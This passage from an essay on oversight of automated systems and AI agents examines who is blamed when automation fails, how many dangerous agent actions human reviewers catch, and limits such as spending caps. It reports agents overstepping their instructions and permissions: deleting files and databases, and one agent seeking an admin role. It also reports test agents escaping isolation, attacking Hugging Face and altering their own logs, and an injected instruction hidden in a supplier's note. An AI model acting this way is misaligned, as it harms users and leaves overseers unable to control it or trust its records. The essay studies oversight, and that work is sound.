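Taking over suddenly combines all of these difficulties. The person has to work out what is happening, remember what to do and do it, often within seconds and after doing nothing for a long time. Google's self-driving car programme decided it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and changed its focus to cars that don't need a human to take over in difficult moments. Few companies that sell agents can remove the need for a human yet, since they still ask users to check the work.

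More warnings help only up to a point. Avery notes that having to pay constant attention in an automated car removes one of the main benefits of automation, because a driver who has to concentrate fully might as well drive. Approval prompts involve the same trade-off, and researchers have begun to measure how much of an agent's work its supervisors notice.

An automated system can be well worth having even if its operators are in an unfair position. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. The remedy may be to keep the system and change who answers for its failures.

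### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

The software had enough time to react. According to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive adds that the software kept changing its classification of her and recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever the company's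 software was driving.

Vasquez was not watching the road. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone, and according to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on it. Fortune also reported that investigators found Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. They also found that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

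The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The NTSB also identified contributing causes, which include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. A second person in the car would have been one such measure.

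Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) recounts that Uber was clear of criminal liability by the following year. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

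Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking at the screen used to monitor the car. The final findings weaken the case for sympathy with her, but they strengthen Elish's wider argument because they identify specific decisions by Uber that made driver inattention more likely and more dangerous.

### A jury divides the fault

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. When the company released its steering feature in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but also that they must keep them on it and could not "abdicate responsibility". That year Tesla also proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which would have given them an approval prompt as well as a disclaimer.

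In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee mostly at fault and Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

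The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the punitive award has no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add safety features that are not industry standard.

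The Foundation's argument treats two separate questions as one. Juries divide responsibility for a crash by comparing the parties, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company could deserve punishment for its share even if a reckless driver's share was twice as large. If the appeal court agrees that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, it could cancel the $200 million in punitive damages and still leave Tesla with 33% of the fault. For AI agents, the division of fault matters more than punitive damages because it lets juries hold both the person and the machine's maker responsible instead of choosing between them.

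### Do people over-blame whoever takes over?

Elish argues from a few famous accidents, which she chose because they illustrate her point. Avery tested the idea with experiments. He told 30 Americans eligible for jury service about 16 accidents in which a self-driving car had handed control to its driver before crashing. The stories differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the situation was and how long after the handover the crash happened. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

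Other groups chose between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company that created it. In another experiment, 130 people read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man then spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert.

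| Who took over | Who else could be at fault | Average score (0 = all on the person who took over, 50 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The AI | 12.5 |
| Driver | The AI's developers | 12.5 |
| Driver | The company that created the AI | 15.4 |
| Judge | An AI adviser | 37.6 |
| Judge | A human adviser | 46.8 |
| Judge, with participants told why handovers are difficult | An AI adviser | 49.4 |

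Avery calls this "fumble bias". It made little difference whether he asked about fault, blame or legal liability. He suggests that people look for someone capable of acting morally, and so blame the human. Participants rated the AI as far less capable of acting morally than the judge or the human expert, and those ratings correlated with blame.

The car experiments are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because nobody knows what the correct score would be. In some of the stories, the driver had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash, so it isn't obviously unfair to blame her. The courtroom experiment is more convincing because its two versions differed only in whether a person or an AI had given the advice. That difference moved the average by about nine points, which is noticeable but far less dramatic than a score of 12.5.

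His explanation also does not easily explain why naming the developers in place of the AI shifted no blame from the driver, since developers are people and can act morally. Avery replies that people may need to find fault with the AI before they look for those behind it. Perhaps they instead blame whoever was there. He also partly doubts Elish's account, because ordinary participants had no reason to protect the reputation of a self-driving car. But her claim that blame protects the technology can still be true, whatever people's motives for blaming.

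The final row of the table is the most useful for defending an operator. A short explanation of why handovers go wrong brought the average back to an even split. But the explanation told participants plainly that handovers set people up to fail, and the experiment involved only about 80 people, so a real trial with experts on both sides might produce a smaller change. The Tesla jury heard a full trial and assigned the company 33%, about twice the 15.4 in Avery's experiment, though one verdict isn't enough to show that the evidence caused the difference.

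### How responsible do overseers feel?

*Don't blame me* examined how responsible overseers themselves felt, whereas Avery asked outsiders whom they blamed. Each of its 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone's flight. When the drone got into trouble, a sound signalled the handover to the participant, who saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the unsuitable actions, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

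Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other participants did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group also decided fastest and most accurately, because the remaining action was correct in every flight except the last.

In the last flight, every action led to the drone crashing, yet participants who had been choosing between actions still felt more responsible afterwards than those who had not. Having a choice seems to have mattered more to them than whether it could prevent the crash. Participants used the option to reject everything in fewer than one in fifty decisions.

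The researchers think designers could be tempted to keep people feeling responsible by offering them choices that change nothing. If the results carry over to AI agents, the two buttons on an approval prompt would be enough to make an operator feel responsible for an action she had no way to judge. The participants were amateurs supervising a simulated drone with nothing at stake, so people who run agents for a living may react differently.

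### Were the blamed operators careless?

Some operators deserve the blame they get. A fair test is to ask what a careful person with ordinary training would have done in the same position. If that person would probably have prevented the harm, the operator was careless. The fault lies mostly with whoever designed the operator's role if a careful person would have done much the same.

A careful person at Three Mile Island would have read the same misleading instruments and might well have shut off the same pumps. In Tempe, the road was lit and the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a careful driver watching the road would have had a good chance of braking or swerving. McGee was the most clearly at fault, since nobody should search the floor for a phone at 62 miles per hour, with or without Autopilot.

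The Air France pilots are harder to judge. Elish herself writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Other crews had the same sensor failure in the preceding months without losing their aircraft. This suggests a better response was possible, but it also means Airbus and Air France had repeated warnings and could have prepared the next crew.

An operator's carelessness doesn't excuse a company that could have foreseen it. Vasquez was at fault for watching her phone, but decades of research had shown that people who monitor reliable machines stop paying attention. Uber removed the second driver anyway, and it was also at fault for running a system in which one person's inattention could lead to a death.

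### From pilots to people who run agents

People who run agents have more choice than most of the people in these accidents. Vasquez didn't write Uber's software or decide how many people would sit in the car, and the pilots couldn't replace the sensors. The translator chose both her agent and its permissions. McGee's situation is closer to hers, since he bought the car and decided when to switch on Autopilot. A jury still assigned a third of the fault to the manufacturer.

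In other respects, the person running an agent is worse equipped than the pilots were. The pilots had licences, years of experience and a cockpit full of instruments, and the appeal court still found their training and information inadequate. Most people who run agents have no training. A stalling aircraft sets off an alarm, but an agent that misinterprets an instruction usually carries on without warning, so the operator may get no prompt to take over. One person with a laptop can also start several agents and leave them running overnight, whereas a pilot flies one aircraft at a time.

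The aviation rule that makes the pilot responsible is the closest parallel to a disclaimer, but pilots have much more support. Airlines must train pilots, regulators certify aircraft, and investigators publish what went wrong so that others can learn from it. Contracts for AI agents assign responsibility in similar language, though operators lack most of that support. An operator who loses money usually has only her own records and a company's support desk to turn to.

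Complacency about automation seems likely to carry over to AI agents. Summer Yue came to trust her agent after it worked on a test inbox, as people do with any machine that usually works. But she was paying attention when it went wrong, so complacency better explains why she gave it access than why she couldn't stop it.

The resemblance is strongest inside companies. A firm that runs agents is the operator, so the disclaimer makes the firm responsible, but one of its employees will have approved the action that caused the harm. She may not have chosen the agent, its permissions or the number of requests she reviews each day. If her employer disciplines her for missing one bad request among hundreds, she is in much the same position as Vasquez would have been if Vasquez had kept her eyes on the road.

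## How much of what an agent does can a person catch?

An employee who misses one bad request among hundreds may be careless, or may be doing as well as anyone could. To find out, someone has to show a bad request to many people and count how many refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a count from August 2026.

### A test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require users' approval before running commands on their computers. Anthropic was about to replace most of those approval prompts with "auto mode", in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic wanted to know whether this automated check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

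Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

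Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
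| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, people caught few of the commands that the software check missed. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the check, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Having a person review the commands that got past the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Automation complacency would produce a fall like this, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so part of the fall may come from their larger share of the later responses rather than from fatigue.

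Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, because it sells Claude Code, including the automated check, and benefits when customers leave the agent running for longer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer with a year's work in the folder probably reads a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to finish a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. People protecting their own work could well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate they would miss most of them.

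Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

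The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Studying one important change is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check let through 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had overstepped.

At least for routine prompts in a long session, Anthropic's experiment therefore weakens one possible justification for the disclaimer in its consumer terms: that the user could have refused the action.

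### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five, for an approval rate of 99.5%. That is just half a percentage point below the rate of a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A third reviewer might refuse 30 harmless requests because she dislikes the agent's style, and approve all five dangerous ones. Her 97% approval rate would make her look more careful than the perfect reviewer.

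The important figure is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, and measuring it requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment measured this share, but its usage figures do not.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A provider would therefore be wrong to assume that users carefully considered every action they approved.

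Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, a plan describes the proposed work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, and they push back when they can make that comparison.

Individual approval prompts often don't let a person catch what an agent is doing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. Some people accept that risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts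 in a session.

Avoiding prompts is common in Claude Code too. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are so broad that they permit almost anything.

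Users who turn off the prompts save hours of clicking and lose a safeguard that caught about one in seven dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Some of these users are reckless, but others may be making a reasonable choice.

### What independent experiments found

Most people who will run agents are not programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who worked outside software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task called for.

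The 34 participants who decided whether to approve each action individually let through 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped, or 40.3%. Thirty of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might be glad of. But 12 let the agent read recent bank transactions, 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't authorise it, whether or not the participant minded, so some of these approvals may have been choices rather than mistakes.

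They also decided quickly. All 18 decisions took an average of 142 seconds, or just under eight seconds each.

More time and better information do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and some steps later the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can tell that the request breaks the user's rule.

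With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Another version connected the relevant steps in a single statement, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw it approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

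The improvement came with slower decisions. A typical decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the connected statement. People also refused slightly more harmless requests. Even with the best display, they still approved one unsafe request in four.

Programmers do not reliably catch a coding agent's mistakes either. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the task's checks but had a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%.

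In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of the checks couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

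In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't use her own confidence to decide when to look again. Experience helped, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other six.

Participants seemed briefly more alert after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obviously failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction fits the long-standing finding that people monitor reliable machines less closely.

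Practice with feedback may help for longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Familiarity with the setup could explain some of that gain. Few people who run agents at home or at work are told about the mistakes they missed.

Results for agents that browse the web are more mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use one. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before.

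*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised OpenAI's Operator on websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

The experiments that counted errors give very different catch rates.

| Experiment | Who checked | How common the errors were | Share caught |
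|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden fault in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

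People caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause. For example, a dangerous command is a different kind of error from an unrequested phone call. But someone who has just refused three requests in a row is more likely to expect another bad one than someone who has approved fifty. Real agents' errors are much closer to one in a session than to half of all requests, so the higher figures in the table probably overstate how much people catch in everyday supervision.

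### Six hours of reading for every hour of work

So far each person has had one agent to supervise and as long as they liked to decide. Someone who runs several agents also has to keep up with them. Suppose an operator has four, and each takes an action every ten seconds:

4 agents × 360 actions an hour = 1,440 actions an hour

1,440 actions × 15 seconds of reading = 21,600 seconds = 6 hours

Every hour the agents work creates six hours of reading. The hours of reading per hour of work equal the number of agents times the reading time per action, divided by the time between actions. Here that is 4 × 15 ÷ 10 = 6.

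The agents' pace is an assumption, but 15 seconds is a realistic reading time. Hossain and colleagues measured 16.3 seconds for ordinary prompts, and people using those prompts approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The reading would take over 13 hours at the 33.2 seconds measured for the study's best display, and a little over three hours at the speed of Yan's participants.

The operator would have to judge an action every 2.5 seconds to keep up alone. Running only one agent would still create an hour and a half of reading every hour. An employer could hire six people to do the reading, but it automated the work to save labour.

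The burden looks hopeless because it includes reading every action, and most actions are trivial, such as opening a file or searching for a word. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. If the same share applied to the four agents, she would need to read about 12 actions an hour carefully, which would take three minutes at 15 seconds each.

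An operator can manage three minutes of review an hour, and could spend far longer than 15 seconds on each action. But something has to pick the right 12 actions out of the 1,440. A list of irreversible actions would also leave out some harmful ones. The file of invoice data became a problem several steps before the agent asked to send it, and each of those steps could have been undone.

### Watching and interrupting

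Many experienced users no longer read every request. In the same study, published in February 2026, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems sensible, since it saves attention for the moments that need it.

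However, the number of interruptions doesn't measure how much harm people prevented, and nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. Users most often stopped Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions were ordinary steering. People who found the agent unhelpful or alarming may also have left long before their 750th session, which would make those who stayed look more trusting.

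People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that sorted the data sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People supervise the most complex work least closely, even though it is the hardest to follow, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

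The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 270 actions in 45 minutes. Few people watch a screen that long without looking away, and participants in several of these studies said they did something else while the agent worked.

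An agent can make supervision easier by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains it to ask, so how well a user can supervise her agent depends partly on the provider's training, which she can't inspect.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should ask instead whether people can monitor and intervene. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. The translator has no such test for a contract or a medical leaflet, so she has to read it with the same skill she would have needed to write it.

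### Losses that took seconds

A person watching an agent can stop harm only if it unfolds more slowly than they can react. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, erased a company's database in nine seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds to answer a single prompt.

A developer's account from September 2026 shows how such a loss can happen despite precautions. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), he was using Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical share-option prices. He told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first 10 of the job's 11 parts went well.

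The last part involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to his original files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. It removed about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 belonged to the working environment. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds, which works out to more than 500 files a second. The deletion also destroyed stored copies that he would have needed to restore earlier versions.

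An approval prompt might not have helped him. Deleting the old test copy was part of the job, so a request to delete it would have looked reasonable. To refuse, he would have had to know that the folders were pointers and guess that the agent would follow them. He learned about the problem from the agent's message afterwards.

The story rests on his own Reddit post, which has since disappeared. By then it had drawn more than 1,400 replies, and according to an automated summary, commenters mostly faulted him for neglecting basic development practices. They had a point, because a separate backup would have made the loss minor. But they focused on the person closest to the failure, as newspapers did after Three Mile Island, even though the agent had gone against his instruction to leave the originals alone.

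Some operators have much less of an excuse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of television. If the report is accurate, the operator made the mistake well before the deletion, by giving an unsupervised agent access to months of irreplaceable work.

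### Can an expert organisation keep up?

OpenAI has a security team, which a lone developer does not, as well as monitoring software and the ability to shut down any agent it runs. It still lost track of its agents in July 2026, when it launched tens of thousands of them to test how well its models could hack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR estimates that about 700 of these went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

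OpenAI was both the provider and the operator of these agents, so it had more control over them than any customer could. It also had warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents using the improvised message board on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

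In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system after an outage, which incidentally wiped the message board. The people leading the rebuild didn't know what the agents had been using the board for. By 8 July the agents had set up another board. They began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came only on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

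By the five tests of practical oversight, OpenAI could see some of what its agents were doing but didn't understand it soon enough to stop them. More alerts might not have helped, since staff had already looked at one and judged it harmless. Someone had to connect an observation in May, an alert in June and an outage in July, each of which different people had handled.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. At 15 seconds each, one person would need about 292 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with around 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

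The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. Agents had looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, an agent had disguised a command. All the disguises METR found were small in scale. But an operator who reviews her agent's work afterwards normally assumes the log is accurate, and she has no independent way to check.

This was an extreme case. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the tests, the agents were assigned to break into software, and many were given impossible tasks. An office that uses four agents to process invoices is unlikely to experience anything similar. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents go wrong, but better evidence that money and expertise alone don't solve the problem of volume.

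OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It still asks individual users, in its service terms, to review what their agents do. This is reasonable for some users. A translator whose agent takes 40 actions to book a conference trip, for example, can read them all in ten minutes.

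## Can operators keep control by setting limits in advance?

An employer can keep control of her firm without watching everything her bookkeeper does. She decides which accounts he can pay from, requires a second signature on large payments, and reviews the books each month. Hardly anyone could read everything that four busy agents do, but if operators can supervise them in the same way, it matters much less that paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

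Baum and colleagues trace this kind of supervision to older research. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided supervising an automated system into five parts: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine runs, and monitoring gets harder as the machine does more by itself. A supervisor who can't keep up can put more effort into the other three parts. The management writer Peter Drucker similarly advised managers to set goals and constraints before delegating work to people, stay out of the way while they do it, and assess the outcome.

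Agents are harder to delegate to than bookkeepers, though. A manager can ask a new bookkeeper whether he understands why a client's file is confidential, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent has had no such professional upbringing, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. They may overstate the difference, since AI models learn from human writing, including a lot about office work. But a model hasn't worked in the operator's office, so the operator has to write down or build into the settings much that an employer could leave unsaid.

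### How each limit works

A spending cap blocks payments once they pass a set amount. *RATION* (2026), which proposes basing an agent's permissions on the user's own request, distinguishes a limit on one action from a limit on the total across many. The agent that reserved 40 hotel rooms at $500 each would have stayed within a limit of $500 per purchase, but a total limit of $500 would have stopped it after the first room. If a card company enforces the total limit, it works however fast the agent acts, even while the operator is asleep. A cap therefore passes two of the five tests of practical oversight, stopping harm in time and coping with volume, but only for money.

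Restricting access does the same for files, accounts and contacts, because an agent can't delete or leak what it can't reach. Anthropic describes a case in which a staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. If Claude's own login hadn't been able to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without the check.

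Access limits work best when the operator sets them before the agent starts. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who warns that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once. The user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen.

Making actions reversible gives the operator more time to catch mistakes. If deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days, a weekly check is enough to recover them, whereas the company that lost its database had nine seconds to react. An agent can also save a message as a draft instead of sending it. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. These measures don't help once a secret has reached someone else.

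Logs let the operator see what happened, usually afterwards. They help her understand it only if she can read them. Baum and colleagues reject any system that produces a million justifications no human could read. A good log also shows patterns across many actions, such as a run of refusals to students, which the operator can correct by changing the instructions. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

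Alerts reduce the volume by selecting a few entries for a person to review. Baum and colleagues propose triggers such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation, or the agent's own uncertainty. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and an operator who gets too many alerts will go back to clicking through prompts. An alert's usefulness also depends on how well its reader understands it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received a useful alert and decided it was harmless.

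A stop control passes only the test of stopping, and only if it works from outside the agent, by ending the program or cutting off its account. Summer Yue sent her agent messages asking it to stop, which is a weaker control. Even with a reliable stop button, a person would be too slow to interrupt a nine-second deletion, so software would have to trigger the stop. For example, a rule could suspend an agent after its hundredth deletion in a minute without human action.

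Operators often don't build these controls themselves and get whichever ones the developer chose. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how 35 developers of agent products handled risk. Nine of them restricted the data or tools an agent could use, 15 limited it to predetermined actions or outputs, and three added timeouts for tasks that ran past their expected time or budget.

### A shopping agent with $500 to spend

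Suppose a user gives a shopping agent a $500 prepaid card and asks it to furnish her home office. The agent also has her email account and home address, because shops ask for both.

If the agent buys five useless chairs at $100 each, the cap limits her loss to $500, even if she never finds out why it bought them. But if the card refills every month and she doesn't check it for six months, she could lose 6 × $500 = $3,000. The cap also limits only what the card pays, not what she owes. Suppose the agent signs her up to rent a desk for 24 months at $40 a month, a total of $960. Without refills, the card would cover twelve payments, or $480, and the rental company could still ask her for the other $480.

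Other losses are unrelated to the balance on the card. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. According to Sataua, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about it.

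EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had a standing setting that let Muse handle messages, but he expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used one it already had. Robb and the buyer made up afterwards, but a violent buyer could have hurt him, and a $500 cap would not have prevented that.

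A defamatory message is also free to send. Suppose the desk arrives broken because a courier dropped it, and the agent posts a review that names the seller and calls them a fraud. The seller might lose one order or most of a year's sales, and might seek compensation from the user.

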